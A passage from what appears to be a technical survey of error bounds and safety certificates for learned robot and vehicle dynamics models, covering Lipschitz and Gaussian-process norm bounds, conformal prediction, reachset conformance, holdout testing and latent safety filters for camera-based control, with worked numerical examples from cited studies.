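The published numbers raise doubt about the guarantee. The actions in the quadrotor data range from −1 to 1, and near hover an action of 1 moves the drone by about 0.1 along one axis in one step. This movement is smaller than ε, so actions in this range cannot always correct an error as large as the bound allows. The errors that occurred were small enough to correct easily.

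For a seven-joint robot arm simulated in the physics program MuJoCo, 2,475 training samples along and around an expert's movements gave an ε of 0.111. The arm strayed from its plans by at most 0.038 in 25 runs, compared with 1.265 for the baseline. In a second task, the arm moved from below a table to above it. It completed all 20 plans without a collision, but its largest deviation was 0.107, just inside the bound of 0.111. The baseline hit the table. The planner checked for collisions by testing random joint positions within ε of the plan. Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss a collision, so they did not establish the separation premise for the arm.

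The feedback mattered as much as the trusted region. In a test with two state variables, the system strayed from its plan by at most 0.199 with feedback, within the bound of 0.215. When the controller replayed the same planner's actions without correcting them, the system strayed by 12.8 on average.

All these tests were simulations without random noise. On a real robot, noise can produce two different outcomes from the same input. The slope between them is then infinite, so the estimate of L fails.

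### Gaussian processes and the norm of a function

A Gaussian process model makes a more detailed smoothness assumption through its *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that describes how closely the outputs at x and x′ are related. A common choice is exp(−r²/(2l²)), where r is the distance between x and x′ and l is a chosen length scale. From the kernel and the data, the method computes a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). With a single exact measurement, σ is 0 at the measured point, 0.80 one length scale away, and nearly 1 far away.

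For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the measurements are, not on what they show. To turn it into an error bound, one has to limit how complicated the true function f can be. The standard measure is its norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, which is the set of functions that the kernel can build. Each such function is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel centred at different points, or a limit of such sums. If the centres are xᵢ and the weights are aᵢ, the norm is

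‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Taller functions have larger norms. Functions that vary sharply within one length scale also have larger norms, because they are sums of bumps with large weights that nearly cancel.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the resulting bound for exact measurements. If ‖f‖ is at most B, then

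|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(B² − ‖μ‖²).

The data determine the norm of the prediction μ, and the amount by which B exceeds that norm limits how far f can depart from μ between measurements. Suppose there is one measurement with the value 1, so that μ is a single bump with norm 1. One length scale away from the measurement, the error is at most 1.4 if B is 2, and at most 7.9 if B is 10.

With noisy measurements, the bound is usually βσ(x), where the factor β is B plus a term for the noise. In their review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) note that such bounds usually depend on unknown quantities, so engineers typically choose β by rule of thumb.

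In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested one such rule, β = 2. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the true function left the supposed bounds at some point in 27% of the data sets, though this rate varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt, which tunes a machine by trying only settings that its bounds mark as safe. With the same rule, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one test function.

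### The objection to the norm bound

A valid formula for β replaces the rule of thumb but still requires a value for B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive B from what they usually know. An engineer may know a car's mass, its top speed and the strongest braking its tyres allow, but no established method converts these into a norm. They conclude that until such a method exists, nobody can ensure in practice that algorithms relying on this bound are safe.

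The norm is hard to guess because it depends on the kernel as well as the function. Wenzel and colleagues calculated exact norms for several simple functions, for x between −1 and 1. For sin(2πx), the norm is 4.5, 21.2 or 64.7 under three increasingly smooth kernels. For |x|, which has a kink at zero, the norm is 1.5 under the least smooth kernel and infinite under the other two.

*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still describes it as an open problem to find a reliable bound that is not too cautious. It suggests, as one practical option, computing the norm of the function fitted to the data and multiplying it by a safety factor, because the fitted norm never exceeds the true one. This fails for the hidden braking curve because all the measured errors are zero, which makes the fitted norm and any multiple of it zero too.

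*Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees* (2026) also assumes a bounded norm, and justifies this by noting that some kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This property makes it plausible that a function with a finite norm lies close to the true one, but it does not supply a number for the certificate.

### Estimating the norm from samples

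Wenzel and colleagues try to obtain that number from measurements. They evaluate the function on finer and finer grids, fit a function to each set of values, and compute its norm. These norms rise towards the true function's norm. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory describes how quickly the gap closes, so they can fit a curve to the norms and extend it to its limit. A second algorithm uses the same theory to estimate an upper bound.

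The estimates were very accurate on one-dimensional test functions, where the true norms are known. For sin(2πx) with the smoothest kernel, the first algorithm gave 64.73, and the true norm is 64.69. With the roughest kernel, the second algorithm gave 4.49873 for the same function, just below the true 4.49880, although Wenzel and colleagues write that it always gave an upper bound. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that the second algorithm doesn't guarantee an upper bound. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that both algorithms are partly heuristic, because they apply a result about ever finer grids to a finite number of points.

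The method also needs exact measurements at any chosen point, and a dense grid of them. The tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 81 per axis in two. At 81 per axis, six dimensions would take about 280 billion points. These conditions suit a function that already exists as a computer program. In their control example, Wenzel and colleagues estimated the norm of a slow controller for a chemical reactor, so that a faster approximation could replace it. They found no violation of the resulting error bound at any of 10,000 grid points. A car's brakes, however, cannot be measured exactly on demand. The method also assumes, in place of a known norm, that the pattern seen on coarse grids continues on finer ones, so it could miss a variation narrower than the finest grid spacing.

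### Bounds for other kinds of noise

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024) improve how the bounds treat noise in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, which covers noise that never exceeds a known limit. They bound the error of a noise-free prediction with a budget formula like the one above, then add a separate term for the noise. For a bound that holds with certainty, they calculate this term as if every noise value pushed the prediction in the same direction. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, they account for independent noise values partly cancelling.

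The table shows their results with a kernel that includes a neural network. Each number is the sum of the errors in all the state variables, averaged over 10,000 test points.

| System | State variables | True error | Certain bound | 95% bound | Earlier 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.72 |
| Nonlinear | 2 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 3.79 |
| Simple car | 3 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.82 |
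| Car with more detailed dynamics | 5 | 0.06 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 4.34 |

The new bounds are much tighter, but for the last system, the bound that holds with certainty is still about 25 times the true error. For a pendulum, Reed and colleagues combined the bounds with a barrier function to calculate an upper limit on the probability of leaving a safe set within ten steps. The 95% bound gave a safety probability of 99.9%, compared with 0% from an older bound. By the same formula, their bound that holds with certainty gives about 23%.

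The 99.9% depends on a disputed step. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* that the 95% bound holds with 95% probability at any one state, but not at all states at once. A noisy data set can violate the bound somewhere even if a violation at any given state is unlikely, and a certificate needs the bound to hold everywhere the machine goes. Reed and colleagues use the largest individual bound in a region as the bound for the whole region, but this does not rule out such a violation.

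Teutsch and colleagues derive bounds that hold for all states at once. They cover bounded noise, noise with occasional very large values, and noise whose successive values are related. Like Reed and colleagues, they still assume a known B. Reed and colleagues cite an earlier technique that they say formally bounds B, but Wenzel and colleagues later maintained that reasonable prior knowledge does not in general yield such a bound.

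Teutsch and colleagues set B too low in their own control example, even though the formula for the function was available. The part of the motion treated as unknown is exp(−x²)·sin(10x), the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/0.005), and B is set to 1. At x = 0.15 and x = −0.15, the function's values are about 0.975 and −0.975. The kernel treats these points as almost unrelated, so any function with both values has a norm of at least √(0.975² + 0.975²) = 1.38. This exceeds B, so the theorem does not cover the example. The reported success rate would not reveal the mistake, because it measures how often the controller found an action that met its constraints, not how often the real motion stayed safe.

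### Doing without the norm

LoSBO, the algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues propose, replaces the norm with a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. If a tested setting has a measured performance of y, and the noise is at most E, then a setting at distance r performs at least as well as

y − E − Lr.

With y = 10, E = 1, L = 2 and a required performance of 5, the algorithm may try settings up to a distance of 2. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose which setting to try next, but safety no longer depends on that model.

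This reply also replaces one assumption with another, but the new one is easier to judge because L is a rate of change in physical units. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They reject estimating it by experiment when no failure is acceptable, because every experiment would already have to be safe. Knuth and colleagues' method would have the same problem on a real robot, since it needs random samples from a region before anyone has shown that the region is safe.

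Lederer and colleagues instead assume that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and that its Lipschitz constant is known or follows from the kernel with high probability. This lets them compute an error bound that holds everywhere at once, without needing the function's norm. They propose choosing the kernel's settings from the engineer's estimates of how large and how steep the function can be.

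Under this assumption, the stated probability partly describes a random draw of the function. Wenzel and colleagues object that control problems usually involve one fixed, unknown function. A car has one braking curve, and a guarantee that holds for 99% of randomly drawn curves may fail for that car every time it brakes. The two assumptions also cover different functions. Lederer and colleagues note that a function drawn from the Gaussian process has probability zero of belonging to the kernel's Hilbert space, where the norm is finite.

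### Contacts and changes of surface

Smoothness assumptions are least plausible when a machine touches something or moves onto a new surface. Suppose a road turns to ice and the available deceleration falls from 5 to 1 m/s² over 5 cm. If the model misses this change, L is at least 80 m/s² per metre. With measurements one metre apart, the Lipschitz bound then allows an extra error of 40 m/s² halfway between them, although the real error never exceeds 4 m/s². For a hard impact, no finite L exists because the next state jumps. A robot foot that just clears the floor keeps moving, while one that just touches it stops. Even a kink, such as the one in |x| at zero, can make the norm infinite.

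*Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) tested how contact affects learning by varying only the stiffness of the surfaces in a simulator. As contact became stiffer, neural networks became harder to train, needed more data and predicted new cases less well. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) learns smooth quantities, such as the distance between two bodies, and uses the laws of contact to compute the jump in velocity at impact instead of fitting it directly. With 60 seconds of real data, it predicted realistic impacts and sticking. This approach makes the model more accurate but does not provide a bound on its error.

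A proof can still cover such a boundary if the engineer knows roughly where it is. On the icy road, the error set could include every deceleration from 1 to 5 m/s² throughout a strip that is certain to contain the edge of the ice, with separate smoothness bounds on either side. Like any wider error set, this one requires the car to approach more slowly, and the strip must cover the whole road if the ice can be anywhere.

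### The wider dispute about proofs and physical models

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving AI systems safe relative to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system affects its surroundings. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs apply only to the model, and that models of complicated physical settings are too rough to support strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to include uncertainty. For a car, this would be an error set, and the disagreement is largely about whether anyone can justify that set. Later work on Gaussian processes supports both sides in part. Fiedler and colleagues' objection is a specific case of Dickson's, since the proof is correct but depends on a number that nobody can derive. Wenzel and colleagues believe their norm estimates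 remove a major obstacle to using learning-based control in practice, though only for functions of a few variables that can be measured exactly. For robots and vehicles, the case for a proof is strongest when the machine stays near its data and physics limits how fast the error can change. Dickson's doubts are more serious when the machine makes contact with objects or drives on unknown surfaces.

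## Bounding model error by sampling

Smoothness bounds depend on a slope or norm that engineers often cannot justify. *Conformal prediction* needs only past errors and the assumption that new cases are statistically like the old ones. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

### Split conformal prediction

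The simplest version uses part of the data to train the model and the rest to measure its errors:

1. Set aside n transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the real next state. These are the calibration data. Train the model on the rest.
2. For each calibration transition, compute a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the real next state.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
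4. Choose an allowed failure probability α and compute the rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Let q be the k-th smallest score. The error set contains every error of size q or less. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.

With 99 transitions and α = 5%, k is 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. With 19 transitions, k is 19, so q is the largest score. With 18 transitions, k is still 19, which is more than the number of scores, so there is no finite bound.

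The guarantee is that a new error has size q or less with probability at least 1 − α. It holds if the calibration scores and the new score are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent measurements under the same conditions have this property. The proof is short:

- By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores (with ties broken at random).
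- If its rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller, so the k-th smallest calibration score, q, is at least as large as the new score.
- The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k.

The proof doesn't depend on the dynamics model, the number of state variables or the shape of the error distribution. A conformal bound therefore doesn't need normally distributed errors, unlike Gupta and Hwang's error bounds. The conformal bound also holds for an inaccurate model, but q will be large.

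Successive transitions from one drive are usually not exchangeable with a transition from another drive, because a gust or a slope affects many of them in a row. An engineer can avoid this by taking one transition at random from each of many drives, or by treating each drive as a single case.

### Why the guarantee is an average

Suppose that 2% of a car's stops are on wet roads, where the deceleration is 2 m/s² lower than predicted, and that the error on dry roads never exceeds 0.5 m/s². With 999 calibration stops and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest error. About 20 of the calibration stops are on wet roads, so q is a dry-road error of at most 0.5 m/s². The bound then fails on every wet road, even though it holds for about 95% of all stops, as guaranteed.

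The 95% is therefore an average over the mix of conditions and may not hold in each state. The bound can meet it even if it always fails in one uncommon condition. The engineer could calibrate wet and dry stops separately, but a finite 95% bound for wet roads would need at least 19 wet stops, which means collecting about 950 stops in all. The controller would also need to identify whether the road is wet or dry.

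The guarantee also averages over the calibration data. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this average from a guarantee that holds, with a stated confidence, for the engineer's own calibration set. With 999 transitions and α = 0.1%, q is the largest score. Averaged over many calibration sets, a new error exceeds q in 0.1% of cases. But in about one set in seven, the largest score is so low that new errors exceed it more than 0.2% of the time (0.998⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.135). To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1% for their own set, the engineer needs about 3,000 transitions.

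### From one step to a whole trajectory

The error premise covers every step up to the horizon K. To keep the failure probability for the whole run at or below δ, the engineer can allow a failure probability of δ/K at each step. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the chances for each step, so the total is at most δ even if the errors at different steps are related.

To keep the chance of failure over 50 steps to 5%, each step may fail with probability α = 0.1%. The rank k is no larger than n only if α is at least 1/(n + 1), so the bound is infinite with fewer than 999 calibration transitions. With exactly 999, the bound is the largest error in the data. For the same 5% chance of failure over 500 steps, a finite bound requires at least 9,999 transitions. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the latent states of a planner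 that works from camera images.

This method requires the error at each step to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. That is doubtful for a braking car, whose speed at step 50 is very different from its speed at step 1. The alternative is to give each run a single score, such as its largest error. Then only the runs must be exchangeable, and 19 of them give a finite bound at 5%. Those 19 runs contain 950 transitions, so the amount of data hardly changes.

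Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, score whole runs differently. They measure how far the real trajectory strays from the predicted one, so the score includes errors that build up over time. Each case is a planning problem with five random obstacles, a start and a goal. For each of 100 calibration problems, they generate ten plans that succeed according to the model, run them on the simulated "true" system, and record the largest deviation at any time in any plan. For new problems, the planner then keeps a distance q from every obstacle and aims for a goal region shrunk by q.

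In one test, Natraj and colleagues trained a neural network model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane on motion without disturbances, then added random disturbances to the true system. They set the target at 90% and tried 100 new problems. Every plan the planner found reached its goal without a collision, compared with about 55% for an ordinary planner on the same problems. With a target of 30%, about 80% of the plans succeeded, so the margin was larger than necessary.

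Natraj and colleagues state that their probability "is not a per-task guarantee". It is an average over planning problems, including those for which the planner finds no plan. If the planner solves only half of the problems, all the failures could be among the solved ones, so a 10% overall failure rate would allow 20% of the executed plans to fail.

### When the controller changes the data

The main objection to conformal bounds is that the controller affects which states the machine visits. An engineer calibrates the error bound on runs with one controller, then uses the bound to build another. The new controller may brake earlier or take a different route, which can bring the machine to states where the model is less accurate. The operating data are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer applies.

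A planner can raise the chance of an error beyond the bound by favouring plans that the model predicts wrongly. Suppose it compares 100 candidate plans, each with a 5% chance of such an error. About five will contain one. If the errors make those plans look shorter or safer than they are, the planner will choose one of them much more often than 5% of the time.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a vehicle is certain to crash despite a 90% guarantee. Let x be the vehicle's distance from a wall and u its commanded velocity. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the vehicle moves opposite to the command.

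- In the calibration runs, the controller always commands u = −0.3. The vehicle starts up to 1 m from the wall and moves away from it, so every run is safe. The error at distance x is 0.3(2 + x). Over runs of two seconds, 90% of the largest errors are below 1.34 m/s.
- The engineer uses 1.34 as the error bound in a barrier condition, which requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x.
- The new controller therefore commands between 0.84 and 1.34 m/s, which the model predicts will move the vehicle away from the wall. Instead, it reaches the wall from every starting point in less than 0.7 seconds. At a distance of 1 m, the error is already 3 × 0.84 = 2.5 m/s, nearly twice the bound.

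A model that reverses the effect of every command is an extreme case. In a milder one, the response of Vamsi and colleagues' racing barrier to steering changed sign at high speed.

### Calibrating on closed-loop runs

The most direct reply is to calibrate with the controller that will be used. The difficulty is that the controller depends on the bound, and the bound on the controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore update them in rounds. They run the current controller, compute a new threshold q from its errors, and choose the next bound r′ so that

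r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the current bound and κ limits how much the errors can grow when the bound, and so the controller, changes. If r is 1, q is 0.8 and κ is 0.3, the smallest valid r′ is about 0.85. The extra 0.05 covers the effect of switching controllers.

They tested this on a simulated vehicle in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs in each of 20 rounds. The target was for the bound to hold throughout at least 90% of runs. A bound calibrated only once held in 66.8% of runs, one recalibrated each round without the extra margin held in 87.2%, and one recalibrated with the margin held in 99.8%. However, none of the three controllers left the safe set in any run, even when the errors exceeded the bound.

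Finding κ raises the smoothness problem again. In their theory, κ depends on how quickly the real dynamics and the controller can change, and it grows exponentially with the length of the run. They suggest estimating it from data if necessary, which again requires an assumption about unmeasured states. As with Knuth and colleagues' random samples, the first round of data may also have to come from runs that nobody has shown to be safe.

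### Staying near the data

A planner can also avoid states unlike those in the calibration data. Knuth and colleagues' planner stays within balls around its training points. *Pixels to Proofs* fits an ellipsoid around the calibration states and requires every computed reachable set to stay inside it.

This prevents the most obvious kind of extrapolation, but it does not make the data exchangeable. For example, a car may make 2% of its stops on wet roads during calibration and 20% during operation, even if its speed always stays within the range of the data. *Pixels to Proofs* states exchangeability as a separate assumption and supports it by varying the starts and goals of the calibration runs.

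### Weighting for a known shift

If the engineer knows how conditions will change, they can correct for it by weighting the calibration stops. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration stops were wet and 980 dry, but 20% will be wet in operation. Each wet stop gets a weight of 10, because wet stops will be ten times as common, and each dry stop gets 80/98, or about 0.82. The 95% level, previously a dry-road error, becomes the 16th smallest of the 20 wet-road errors, about 2 m/s². The car must approach more slowly because the bound now reflects operating conditions.

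Engineers often know only that conditions will not change by more than a certain amount. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how to enlarge the bound to cover every distribution within a set distance of the calibration data. One such distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. If that change is at most 3%, calibrating for a failure rate of 2% guarantees a rate of at most 5% in operation. But if the share of wet stops rises from 2% to 20%, the change is at least 18%, and this method cannot guarantee 5% with any finite bound.

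### Planning beyond the training data

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) combines weighting with online adaptation for machines that must cross regions without data. It weights each calibration point by ρᵈ, where d is the point's distance from the planned state and action and ρ is between 0 and 1, so nearby points count more. A second network estimates the shape of the error set at each state and action, and the weighted scores determine the set's size. The planner uses these error sets to compute reachable sets, which it keeps clear of obstacles. It then carries out the first action, adds the newly observed error to the calibration data and plans again.

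With weights, the guaranteed probability is 1 − α minus a *coverage gap*, which measures how different the calibration errors are from the new one. Srinivasan and colleagues bound the gap by assuming that the error distribution changes gradually with the state and action. Their formula contains the rate of this change, another smoothness constant that nobody knows in advance. A smaller ρ can reduce the gap by shifting weight to closer points, but if the total weight is too small, the bound on model error becomes infinite. For the car they chose ρ = 0.97, so a point 23 units away has half the weight of one at the planned state.

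In the "friction car" simulation, the training data covered two areas with an empty strip between them. Every route from start to goal crossed the strip, where the car's acceleration changed and a force absent from the training data steered it towards an obstacle. In ten runs each, an ordinary planner failed twice, a planner with one fixed error bound failed once, and the full method never failed. The steering force switched on abruptly at the edge of the strip, so the test violated the assumption of gradual change.

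Their other main test used a quadcopter with 12 state variables and an unfamiliar layer of air, 20 cm thick, around a spherical obstacle. In this layer the quadcopter's downward acceleration increased by up to 0.2 m/s². The new method succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four of ten for the ordinary planner. One of its two failures was a numerical problem that did not cause a collision. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the reachable sets may need to grow faster in unfamiliar regions. If both planners were equally reliable and the runs independent, the new one would still do better by at least this much in about one in twelve comparisons this small.

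The experiments also show a delay in online adaptation. When a car entered an unfamiliar region, its prediction errors fell outside the computed error sets until the planner had collected new data. The premise that errors stay inside these sets was therefore false just as the car entered the region, and the car could hit an obstacle there before the bound adjusts. Adaptation was faster with 2,250 initial calibration points than with 4,250, because each new point had more influence.

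Replanning also weakens the guarantee. Srinivasan and colleagues allow a 10% failure probability over 15 steps, or 1/150 per step. Each time the planner replans, the first step of the new plan adds another 1/150 to the bound on total failure probability. Even with no coverage gap, the bound reaches 100% after 150 replans, or 7.5 seconds at the quadcopter model's time step of 0.05 seconds. The theorem guarantees nothing after that, though the real failure rate may be much lower.

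### Reachset conformance

When there are enough data, conformal prediction leaves out the largest errors by design. *Reachset conformance* instead requires the model's reachable sets to contain everything the real machine does. According to *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025), Althoff and Dolan introduced the idea in 2012, and Roehm and colleagues formalised it in 2016.

The full definition of reachset conformance covers every allowed starting state and every sequence of actions. If a model meets it, the real machine cannot reach any obstacle outside the model's reachable sets. Nobody can test every case, so *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this definition from the one used in practice, which requires only that the reachable sets contain the measurements recorded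 in a finite list of tests.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes a method in which the engineer enlarges the error set step by step until all the measurements fit. Suppose a model predicts a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and the recorded values run from 4.3 to 5.6. The error set must run from −0.7 to +0.6. If a later test gives 4.1, the lower limit moves to −0.9. Newer methods use linear programming to find error sets that fit the data while keeping the reachable sets as small as possible.

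Lützow, Urbano and colleagues applied the approach to a car's brake system on a test bench. They report that one model covered all operating conditions and hardware variants, and that they could update its error set after a design change without rebuilding the model. They also prove that models of separate parts remain conformant when joined. If a system has five parts with four versions each, engineers can therefore test 20 part versions instead of 1,024 combinations.

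An error bound that covers all the recorded behaviour may not cover new behaviour, such as a car's first stop on a wet road. Exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the recorded and new errors is equally likely, gives a limited guarantee. The smallest interval that contains n recorded errors runs from the lowest to the highest. A new error falls outside it only if it is the lowest or highest of all n + 1, which has a probability of at most 2/(n + 1), or 2% with 99 recorded errors. For errors with 12 components, the smallest box depends on the lowest and highest value of each component, and so on at most 24 records, which makes the limit 24/(n + 1).

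Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, derive probability bounds for new behaviour that also apply to nonlinear models and error sets of other shapes. In tests on two simulated systems and data from an industrial robot, their models covered new behaviour more reliably than baselines that included split conformal prediction, and their sets were similar in size or smaller. These bounds still require the new runs to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

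Reachset conformance is also weaker than the error premise. Suppose a model allows a pendulum to stay at an angle of +a or −a, but never to move between them. Its reachable set then contains both angles at every step. A recording that jumps from +a to −a fits these sets, although the model cannot produce it. Reachset conformance is enough for a proof that compares the reachable set with an obstacle at each step. A barrier function relies on each step following from the last, so it needs *simulation conformance*, the stricter requirement that the model reproduce the recorded sequence of states.

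### What a number of safe trials can prove

After choosing an error set or a controller by any method, an engineer can test it on new runs and count the failures. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) calls this the holdout method. It proves that conformal prediction, when adapted to allow for a number of failures not known beforehand, gives a strictly weaker guarantee than the holdout method.

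If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

In one task in *Pixels to Proofs*, two simulated robot arms moved a rope around an obstacle in 35 trials without a collision. The formula gives an upper bound of 8.2% on the collision rate, so this result is compatible with about one collision in every 12 attempts. In another task, an arm had to keep its gripper below a set height. It exceeded that height in two of 35 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 17% on the violation rate.

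For Wu and colleagues' ten million safe runs, the bound is three failures per ten million runs. The quadrotor runs last ten seconds each and total about 28,000 hours of flight, so the bound is about one failure in 9,000 hours.

Certification guidance for large passenger aircraft requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", usually taken as no more than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. For cars, the UN's benchmark is a competent human driver. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse than this average. Any change to the software could make the earlier miles less relevant.

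Conformal prediction has the same limit. An engineer who wants errors to exceed the bound only once in a billion hours would need about a billion hours of calibration data to get a finite bound. Collisions could be far rarer than errors that exceed the bound, as in the maze. But to use that difference in a proof, the engineer would have to show what happens after such an error.

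## Certificates computed from camera images

An engineer can bound a model's error by sampling, which means comparing predicted states with measured ones. A robot that steers by camera has no measured state for this comparison, because the pixel values don't directly give quantities such as the distance to an obstacle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 of these values. A latent world model replaces the true state with a latent state, which a network called the encoder computes from the image.

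This makes both parts of the description premise harder to satisfy. Nobody can check directly that the true starting state lies in the assumed set. Engineers also cannot write "touching the wall" as a formula in latent numbers, because those numbers have no individual meaning, so the unsafe set must also be learned from images labelled safe or unsafe.

### Safe and unsafe situations with the same latent state

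A camera image can lack information that a safety filter needs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter that used only colour images failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also received infrared images never failed. Ordinary accuracy scores understated the problem. A simple classifier trained on the encoded colour images labelled 87% of test images correctly, but its accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe classes was only 63%.

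An encoder can also discard information that the image contains. Training usually rewards latent states that are easy to predict, and an encoder can produce such states while ignoring an obstacle. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze containing one block. They built 600 pairs of scenes. Within each pair, the ball's position, speed and proposed action were the same, and only the block's position differed, making the action safe in one scene and causing a collision in the other. The encoder of an ordinary world model gave the two scenes in each pair almost identical latent states, although the block was visible in the images.

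Any filter that reads only the latent state and the action gives the same output for both scenes in such a pair when the action is the same, so it is wrong in one of them. A better classifier or a monitor that reads the same latent state has the same limit.

The problem remains after calibration. Mootz and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazardous actions. In the test data, the filter accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions but 15.3% of those made hazardous by the block. As with the rare wet roads in the braking example, the average met its target even though the filter missed one kind of hazard much more often.

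A separate encoder trained only on safety labels did much better. Its filter gave the right answer in both scenes for 86% of the pairs and accepted 2.9% of the block hazards. It rejected 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the ordinary encoder. Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training helped little and separated only 10% of pairs. These results come from one maze and one world model.

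### Safety filters inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the *latent safety filter*, which computes an approximate Hamilton–Jacobi value function inside a learned world model:

1. Train an encoder and a latent dynamics model on recorded images and actions.
2. Train a classifier ℓ that is positive for the latent states of safe images and negative for those of unsafe ones.
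3. Use reinforcement learning on simulated latent trajectories to fit a value function V that approximately satisfies V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}, where z′ is the predicted next latent state after action a.
4. In operation, predict the next latent state for each proposed action. If V there is above a threshold, carry out the action. Otherwise, replace it with the action that the learned safety policy recommends.

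V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible. A negative V means that, according to the model, the robot cannot avoid failure, even if the current image still looks safe. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier recognised a failure only when the blocks had fallen, 28 steps into the run. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

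The strongest result concerns a simulated car that moves at 1 m/s and must steer around a round obstacle. The true state has only three variables, so Nakamura and colleagues could use a grid to compute exactly which states are safe. The filter, which received images and the car's heading, classified 97.6% of states correctly and misclassified an unsafe state as safe in 0.3% of cases. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller could, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the true state.

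The method can also handle failures that are hard to describe in equations. In a hardware test, a robot arm lifted an open bag of sweets using a controller trained on unsafe grasps. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to obstacle avoidance on a walking robot.

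A latent safety filter is not a certificate. Gupta and Hwang's equation assumes the worst error in an error set, but the latent equation has no error set and uses the model's expected prediction. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution to the latent equation would avoid failure only in the robot's "representation of the world".

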